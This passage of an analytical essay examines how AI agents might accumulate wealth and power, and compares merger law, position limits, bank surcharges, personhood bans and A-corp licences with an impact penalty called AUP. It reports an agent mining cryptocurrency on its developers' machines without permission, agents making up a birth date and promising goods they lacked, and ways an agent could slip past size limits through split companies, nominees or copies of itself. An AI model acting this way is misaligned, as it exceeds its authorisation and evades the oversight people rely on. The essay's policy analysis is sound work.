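None of these agents took resources by breaking into anything. The clearest case of unauthorised acquisition comes from a technical report on ROME, an AI agent that a team linked to Alibaba trained to carry out software tasks. The team found that during training the agent had used their computers to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to. Mining is legal in many countries, but the agent had no permission to use the machines that way.

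The agents in MMM-Bench behaved better than those in the Bottleneck Labs trials, with some exceptions. Fable refused to enter a false date of birth on a sign-up form, while Gemini 4 Neon made one up twice and promised customers things it did not yet have. The MMM-Bench agents were newer models and had stricter rules, so it is hard to know whether the models or the rules made the difference.

After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic wrote that more capable and autonomous AIs may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight. The real businesses provide little evidence for this so far, because the agents were told to make money and mostly failed. Their failures are also only weak evidence against it, because agents that can't yet run a shop profitably have had no chance to show what they would do with the profits.

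### How money can protect itself

Human companies can use money to gain power, then use that power to protect their money. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales calls this a "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence.

The circle begins with market power: a company that faces little competition earns more than it otherwise would, so it has more to spend on politics and more to lose if the rules change. It might lobby for a licence requirement that a new competitor would struggle to meet. If it succeeds, its profits are safer and it can afford to lobby again. Its customers would each lose only a little from the rule, so few have reason to organise against it. The whole process can be legal, since lobbying and making a profit are both lawful.

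Zingales does not think every rich company ends up in this position. How much political power money can buy depends on a country's institutions, including its press, courts and campaign finance rules.

Cowgill, Prat and Valletti tested part of the argument in *Political Power and Market Power*, using mergers between US companies from 1999 to 2017. They compared spending on lobbying before and after the companies merged, and found that mergers led to large, lasting increases. The evidence that mergers increased campaign contributions was weaker. The findings are relevant to the hardware shop because buying a rival is a merger. A single shop is too small to lobby anyone, but the lobbying result suggests that a long series of purchases could bring political influence that would not be visible in any one of them.

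### What lobbying brings in

One estimate of the return on lobbying comes from a tax holiday that the US Congress passed in 2004. For a limited time, companies could bring home foreign profits and pay an effective tax rate of 5.25% on them, instead of up to 35%. In *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (2009), Alexander, Mazza and Scholz compared what 93 companies spent lobbying for the measure with what they later saved. The companies spent about $283 million and saved about $62.5 billion, or more than $220 for every dollar spent.

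This return of 22,000% can mislead because it comes from a campaign that succeeded and attributes all the savings to lobbying. If the lobbying raised the chance of the law passing by only one percentage point, it was worth $625 million in expected savings, or about $2.20 for each dollar spent. A company could also have had its tax cut without spending anything on lobbying, because the law applied to every company with foreign profits. More than 800 companies used it, and most of them had not lobbied for it.

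*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2016) did model this chance and arrived at a similar figure. The study covered all the federal energy bills in one two-year Congress and the lobbying on them, and estimated how much the spending changed each bill's chance of becoming law. The effect was very small, but energy policies are worth so much to companies that the average return was still over 130%.

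Other research has found less evidence that money buys political influence. In 2003, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder asked why there was so little money in US politics, given how much government policy is worth, and reviewed about forty studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In three out of four cases, contributions either had no significant effect or seemed to have the opposite effect to what the donor wanted. Contributions differ from lobbying, which can also give officials information they need, so both sets of findings can be right. Together they suggest that money buys companies some influence, but far less reliably than one would expect from the 22,000% figure.

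### Prosecutors and large companies

Wealth might also protect a company that breaks the law. US prosecutors often settle with a company instead of taking it to trial. The company pays a penalty and promises to reform, and the prosecutors drop the charges or never file them. In *Too Big to Jail* (2014), the law professor Brandon Garrett found that companies that received these agreements tended to be much larger than companies that were convicted.

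Few people went to prison in these cases either. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), Garrett examined 306 agreements from 2001 to 2014 and found that prosecutors had charged individual employees in only 104 of them (34%).

HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, is the usual example. In 2012 it admitted failing to stop drug cartels from laundering money through its accounts and paid $1.9 billion, about a month of its pre-tax profits, to avoid prosecution. The US attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators the next year that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute, although he later said that no bank was too big to jail.

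Part of this pattern has innocent explanations. Large companies have departments that look for wrongdoing and report it, which earns them better terms. Prosecutors also worry about punishing employees who did nothing wrong. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its conviction in 2002, and thousands of people lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. But this fear may be exaggerated. Gabriel Markoff looked for other cases and found no publicly traded company that failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010.

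If prosecutors do go easier on large companies, the threshold model's assumption that a richer agent has more to lose is weaker. A rich agent whose business had become too important to close could risk losing only a month's profit.

### Companies that lost their position

Size has not protected every company. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaking US sanctions and agreed to pay almost $9 billion, more than its net profit for the previous year. Governments have also broken up some of the largest companies. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that divided the oil company Standard Oil into 34 businesses, and in 1984 the telephone company AT&T gave up its local networks. The Standard Oil break-up reduced the company's control of the oil market, but its owners kept their shares in the new businesses, and John D. Rockefeller grew richer as those shares rose.

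Competition removes far more companies than courts do. Kodak dominated photographic film for most of the twentieth century, then filed for bankruptcy in 2012 after its customers switched to digital cameras. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp et al., 2015) tracked more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009, and found that about half of any group disappeared within roughly ten years. Older companies were as likely to disappear in a given year as young ones, whereas we would expect them to be safer if wealth reliably protected companies. But many of these companies disappeared because another company bought them, in which case their assets kept growing under a different name.

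### How far companies resemble AI agents

A company is in some ways a good analogy for a wealthy AI agent. It is a legal person, as an A-corp or a Delaware AIC would be, and it can outlive the people who manage it. An AI-run business could also outlive the model that runs it, although the replacement model might pursue different goals.

Reinvestment matches less closely, because companies put some profits back into the business but their owners usually want to be paid. William Lazonick calculated that 449 of the largest US companies spent 91% of their profits from 2003 to 2012 on dividends and on buying back their own shares. A business that earns 10% a year on its assets, keeps only 9% of its profits and raises no new money will be about 1.3 times as large after 30 years. An agent that earned the same return and kept everything would be more than 17 times as large. Human owners have slowed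 accumulation by spending the proceeds, and an agent without such owners would not have that limit.

A human company has to find and train each new manager, whereas an AI manager can be copied. In MMM-Bench one model managed five businesses at once, and Andon Labs is now opening Pion, the software that runs the company's own AI businesses, to other people. Copies still cost money to run, and Luna's AI bill of about $4,000 a month is as much as some human managers earn. But a copy is ready immediately, and it would share any profitable strategy the original had, along with the original's mistakes. When Anthropic gave Claudius an AI manager based on the same model, the manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused.

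Agents also have an advantage in speed. The US government sued AT&T in 1974, and the break-up took effect ten years later. That was slow even for a company that had to lay cables and hire staff to grow. The agents in MMM-Bench opened fifteen businesses and found their first customers within 77 hours. A similar lawsuit against a fast-growing AI business might end long after the business had become unrecognisable.

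The largest difference may be a company's dependence on people. To do something seriously wrong, a company usually needs many employees to go along with it, and any of them can refuse, resign or talk to a prosecutor. Luna still needs people to open the door and stock the shelves, and they ignore some of its instructions. As machines take over more of this work, fewer people will be able to object. An AI agent leaves a fuller written record than most managers, and Bottleneck Labs could read its agents' reasoning about the invoices word for word. But it stopped the Qwen agent only after strangers had complained about the emails.

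## Laws and rules that limit accumulation itself

A company can reach a legal limit on its size without breaking a contract, deceiving a customer or injuring a competitor. Governments have set such limits on mergers, commodity trading, large banks and television owners, so external incentives can discourage accumulation itself. But each limit covers only one kind of holding or one way of growing, and none measures what an owner could do in general, which attainable utility preservation (AUP) tries to measure.

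### Buying a competitor

Merger control is the body of law that applies most directly to the hardware shop's purchase of its rival. In the United States, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. In 2026 the rule generally covers deals worth at least $133.9 million, and filing fees run from $35,000 to $2.46 million. The government can go to court to stop any purchase that may substantially lessen competition. It must predict the effect on the market, but it doesn't need to show that either company behaved badly.

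To review a merger, US agencies begin with an index of concentration, which is the sum of every company's squared percentage share of the market. If five shops each make 20% of a town's hardware sales, the index is 5 × 20², or 2,000. If two of them merge, it becomes 40² + 3 × 20², or 2,800. Under their 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume harm when a merger raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. This merger does both, so it would be suspect even if both owners were happy with it.

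Antitrust agencies may challenge a deal of any size, but they learn about most deals from filings, so they would probably never learn of one below the filing threshold. In 2001 that threshold rose from $15 million to $50 million. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, found that enforcement against the newly exempt mergers then fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors in that range became more common.

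A company can also grow through many purchases that are each too small to report. The 2023 guidelines let the agencies judge such a series as a whole, and that year the Federal Trade Commission sued a company that had bought more than a dozen anaesthesia practices in Texas. Merger control doesn't cover growth from reinvested earnings, so an agent could open fifty shops of its own without ever filing a merger notice.

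### Limits on what one owner may hold

Position limits in commodity markets cap how much a trader may hold, however the trader acquired it. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. A trader who held most of the contracts to buy corn this month could demand a very high price from sellers who had no corn to deliver. The US regulator therefore limits each trader to 1,200 corn contracts in the delivery month, or 6 million bushels. Traders at the limit forgo whatever a larger position would have earned, and those who exceed it risk a fine even if they never tried to force up the price.

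Businesses may exceed the limit if they use futures to protect themselves against price changes in goods they deal in. The regulator therefore treats identical holdings differently depending on their purpose, which AUP cannot do. The limits also cover options on futures. An option whose value moves half as much as the futures price counts as half a contract.

The largest banks face a capital surcharge instead of a ban. Under international standards, regulators score them on five equally weighted categories: size, links with other financial institutions, complexity, cross-border business, and how hard the bank would be to replace. A bank with 4% of the worldwide total in every category scores 400 and must fund an extra 2% of its risk-weighted assets with shareholders' money instead of borrowing. The surcharge starts at 1% for a score of 130 and rises in steps to 3.5%.

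For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, a 2% surcharge requires $20 billion more in funding from shareholders. If shareholders expect to earn 10% a year and lenders would have accepted 4%, the surcharge costs the bank about $1.2 billion a year. By 2025, no bank had reached the highest surcharge level.

The surcharge is meant to make a large bank's failure less likely, so it depends on how much damage the failure would do, not on what the bank could achieve. Scores are also relative to other banks, so if every large bank doubled in size, no bank's score would change. An agent under AUP would be penalised for doubling its abilities regardless of what its competitors did.

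In 2004 the US Congress capped at 39% the share of US households that one owner's television stations may reach. A station counts whether or not anyone watches it, although UHF stations count for only half. An owner that exceeds the cap by buying stations has two years to get back under it, but one that exceeds it because the population of its cities has grown can keep all its stations.

The 39% cap was just above the share that the two largest owners, Viacom and News Corporation, already had. Congress had considered a cap of 35%, which would have forced both to sell stations. Any limit on accumulation is at risk of being loosened, because the companies close to it have the most money to spend on changing it.

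### Breaking up monopolies without proof of fault

Around 1970, reformers in the United States wanted limits on company size across the whole economy. In 1968, a task force appointed by President Johnson and led by the law professor Phil Neal recommended that the government break up concentrated industries without having to prove any offence. The proposal covered industries with sales of at least $500 million in which four or fewer companies had held 70% of the market for most of a decade. Companies with more than 15% of the market would have had to shrink to a target of no more than 12%.

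Senator Philip Hart's Industrial Reorganization Act, which Hart introduced in 1972 and again in 1973, went further. It would have presumed monopoly power in any of three situations:

- A company earned more than 15% a year on its net worth, after tax, for five years out of seven.
- An industry had no substantial price competition for three years.
- Four or fewer companies made at least half of an industry's sales.

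A company could have defended itself by showing that its power came only from valid patents, or that breaking it up would lose substantial economies of scale.

Congress passed neither proposal. President Nixon appointed a second task force under the economist George Stigler, and it did not support breaking up concentrated industries. Large companies opposed Hart's bill, which would have led to years of litigation over seven major industries, and Hart died in 1976.

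Economists were also losing confidence in the underlying theory, which held that companies in concentrated industries earn high profits because they avoid competing. Harold Demsetz argued in *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy* (1973) that if this were true, small companies in those industries should also benefit from the high prices. In his data, profits rose with concentration only for the largest companies. This suggested that they had grown because they were more efficient, in which case breaking them up would raise costs.

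The same objection applies to AUP, which also doesn't distinguish a better shop from a more threatening one, but it is less decisive there. Demsetz showed that size is a poor sign of collusion. If the worry is instead that an agent has the wrong goals, efficiency isn't reassuring, because it would also make the agent better at pursuing those goals.

### State laws on AI personhood

US states have started to pass laws that deny AI systems legal personhood, which the systems would need to own anything themselves. These laws set no limit on size. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts such bills in twelve states since 2022. The table shows where seven states stood in early December 2026.

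| State | Status | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho | In force since July 2022 | Bars personhood for AI |
| North Dakota | Enacted 2023 | Defines "person" without banning AI personhood |
| Utah | In force since May 2024 | Bars courts and other public bodies from granting or recognising it |
| Tennessee | Enacted April 2026 | Excludes AI from "person" in the state's laws |
| Ohio | Bill in a House committee | Would also bar AI from owning property or managing companies |
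| Oklahoma | Bill passed the House, stalled in the Senate | Would have denied AI legal rights |
| Kentucky | Proposed September 2026 | Would deny personhood and stop people using AI as a shield from criminal liability |

Liebman (2026) explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition from their bill before passing it, leaving only a definition, although AI Frontiers counts the law as a ban. The original version would have denied personhood to corporations too. The Tennessee entry is based on FastDemocracy's record of the bill's progress, *HB 849* (2025), and the Kentucky entry on James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026). Oklahoma's bill was one of three on AI that got no further than the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

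Idaho's law was mainly a reaction to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) exempts from the ban any corporation or other business entity that the state recognised before July 2022. Liebman cites Linda Halsey's argument that the ban still conflicts with the legal status of corporations that AI systems operate. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines personhood to include duties as well as rights, so Utah's ban covers both. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal advocacy group, challenged that law as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025).

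Ohio's bill, the General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, is the most detailed. It would bar AI systems from owning property, holding financial accounts, or serving as officers, directors or managers of a company. A system's assets would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The bill is unlikely to pass this year. News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* reports that Thad Claggett, who sponsored the bill and chairs its committee, said in November that none of the committee's AI bills was ready for a vote. Legislators have until mid-December.

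Even Ohio's bill would do little to limit accumulation. The hardware shop's money already belongs to its human owner, so the agent could buy a hundred rivals in the owner's name. The owner could get around the ban on AI managers by taking the title of manager and approving whatever the agent recommended. These laws mostly concern ownership, but an agent's power depends on what it can direct. AI Frontiers points out that the laws already in force don't settle whether an AI may run a corporation.

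Laws that bar an AI from owning anything do remove one possible restraint, because a court then has nothing to take from it. Ohio's bill would instead make the owner or user liable for harm, and would let victims pursue the people behind a deliberately underfunded company. That should work well when a person can supervise the agent, but less well when its decisions are too fast or too complicated to check.

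AI Frontiers accepts that legal rights might help an AI gain wealth or political power at other people's expense, but suggests narrower bans, such as on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market. A ban on access would restrict accumulation far more than a ban on personhood, because it would also cover money that an agent controls but does not own. It would have prevented every business in MMM-Bench from making any sales.

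### Licences and taxes tied to size

An A-corp, a proposed type of company that people own and AI agents run, would be easier to limit because it would have its own assets and public record. Arbel and colleagues suggest that voters could require licences that tie an A-corp's size to its record of trustworthiness. They don't say how such a licence would work, but one version might cap each A-corp's assets at 10 at first and double the cap after every year without a violation.

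After five such years the limit would be 320, past the 300 at which the agent in the threshold model stopped obeying the law. An agent that reasoned this way would reach that limit with a perfect record. Good conduct is evidence only about how an agent will act in similar situations, so a regulator would eventually have to stop raising the limit, however good the record was. A very low starting limit is also risky, because in the same model an agent with only 10 had too little to lose.

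Arbel and colleagues also propose a public registry that shows what each agent may do on an A-corp's behalf. An agent might be allowed to spend up to $10,000 in only one market until a certain date. Anyone dealing with it could check this within a second, and a larger purchase would fail like a card payment over the limit. This would block a single oversized deal but not steady growth, because an agent limited to $10,000 per purchase could still spend $1 million in a hundred purchases unless the registry also tracked the total.

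They also suggest taxing A-corps' assets and redistributing the money. They argue that taxes might distort AIs' behaviour less than people's, since an AI may have no sense of leisure and so no reason to work less. A tax would still leave A-corps less money to reinvest, so they would grow more slowly. In the earlier example of gradual disempowerment, AI-run businesses that grew by 10% a year, against 3% for everyone else, held half of all wealth after about 70 years. A yearly tax of 2% on their assets would delay this to about 101 years, even if nobody else received the revenue. A tax of about 6.4% would stop their share from rising.

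AUP penalises the shop agent once for buying the rival, whereas the agent would owe this tax every year it kept the rival's shop. The tax would also be easier to calculate, but it would not cover anything without a market price, such as a supplier's loyalty.

### Instructions from developers

AI developers have written rules about power into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, tells Claude to avoid "seeking to gain or maintain power in unauthorized ways". Anthropic also hopes Claude will show a "willingness to refuse power it shouldn't be granted". OpenAI's Model Spec limits the company's models to goals that follow from their instructions, and rules out pursuing aims of their own such as "accumulating compute, data, credentials, or other resources". It also tells models acting as agents to control side effects.

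These documents instruct the agent to follow something like an impact penalty, but authorisation matters far more in them than in AUP. If the owner approves buying the rival, the shop agent has authority to buy it and is pursuing the owner's goal, so neither rule clearly forbids the purchase, but AUP would still penalise it. Anthropic's hope that Claude will refuse some power even when someone offers it is closer to AUP, though it leaves Claude to judge how much power is too much.

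An instruction to raise profits doesn't settle what the owner has authorised, and Claude Opus 5's plan for a second vending machine suggests that written principles alone don't reliably settle it either. Written principles may still have a large effect, since short instructions in a prompt changed most of a model's answers in Hoscilowicz's study. The scenarios in that study, however, had little to do with trade.

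### Comparing the rules with AUP

The rules differ from AUP in what they measure, where the penalty begins, whether they count options and influence, and who can observe the result.

| Rule | Measures | Cost begins | Options and influence | Who can observe it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUP | Changes in the agent's abilities | With any change | Both, if they affect an auxiliary goal | Someone who can model what the agent could do |
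| Merger control | Value of the deal, market shares | At a threshold, then by judgment | Influence over competition | Agencies, from filings |
| Position limits | Contracts held | At a fixed number | Financial options only | Exchanges and the regulator |
| Bank surcharge | Share of worldwide activity | At a score of 130, then in steps | Dependence on the bank, in part | Regulators, from yearly reports |
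| Television cap | Households in reach | At 39% | Reach, as a proxy for influence | Anyone with the licence records |
| A-corp licence | Size, probably assets | At the licensed limit | Probably neither | The registry |
| A-corp tax | Assets | Immediately, unless exempt | Only if they have a price | Tax authorities |
| Developers' rules | Authority and need | Where the model judges | Both, in principle | Mostly the developer |

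Quantities that are easier for outsiders to observe are worse measures of general power. An exchange can see every corn contract, but no record shows which officials would return an agent's calls. AUP and the developers' rules cover options and influence more broadly than the others, but they are also the hardest for a regulator to check. Even the developer would struggle to calculate what a large language model could achieve from every position it might reach.

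An advantage of a threshold is that small businesses can ignore it. AUP, by contrast, penalises an agent's first shop as heavily as a much later purchase that improves its abilities by the same proportion, even though the first shop threatens nobody. But a threshold works only if someone knows roughly where the danger begins. Commodity regulators can estimate how much corn is available for delivery and set the limit well below that. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much money or computing power an AI agent would need to escape control.

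### Lost growth, split companies and borrowed names

Limits on size discourage some useful growth. In France, many labour rules start to apply when a company has 50 employees, and unusually many companies stay just below that size. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated that these rules cost France about 3.4% of GDP, or 0.9% if wages could fall freely. The more productive companies stayed too small, and workers remained in less productive ones. A limit on AI-run businesses could likewise keep the agents that serve customers best from growing enough.

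Companies can also rearrange their holdings around the date when regulators measure them. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2019) found that large banks reduced some of their activities at year-end, when regulators calculate the scores for the surcharge. An AI agent that managed its accounts by the minute could time such changes more precisely.

A more thorough way around a limit is to split one business into many. Arbel and colleagues doubt that AIs would create huge numbers of A-corps, because each would need registration and capital, and dividing a business makes it harder to run. They observe that AT&T hasn't set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers, but AT&T faces no limit on the size of each subsidiary. If an A-corp could hold only 100 units of a resource, an agent that wanted to control 10,000 would have a strong reason to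 set up a hundred A-corps.

Commodity regulators apply position limits to the combined holdings of accounts under common ownership or control. In 1977 members of the Hunt family of Texas held more than 20 million bushels of soybean futures between them, when the limit was 3 million for each trader. A federal appeals court ruled that they had acted together, so the limit applied to their combined holdings.

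Each of the hundred A-corps would need an identifiable human owner, so the agent might pay nominees to lend their names. If each A-corp earned 10 a year and its nominee charged 1, avoiding the limit would cost a tenth of the profits. A registry that listed only the nominees would show a hundred small, unconnected businesses. Finding out who controls a company is already difficult, and in 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from a rule requiring them to report their true owners.

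The test of common control is even harder to apply to copies of a model. Suppose a hundred unconnected shopkeepers each hire the same model. If the law counts the copies as one agent, the shops may exceed the limit just because the model is popular. If it counts them separately, an agent that has placed its own copies in a hundred shops stays within the limit unless someone finds out that they are working together.
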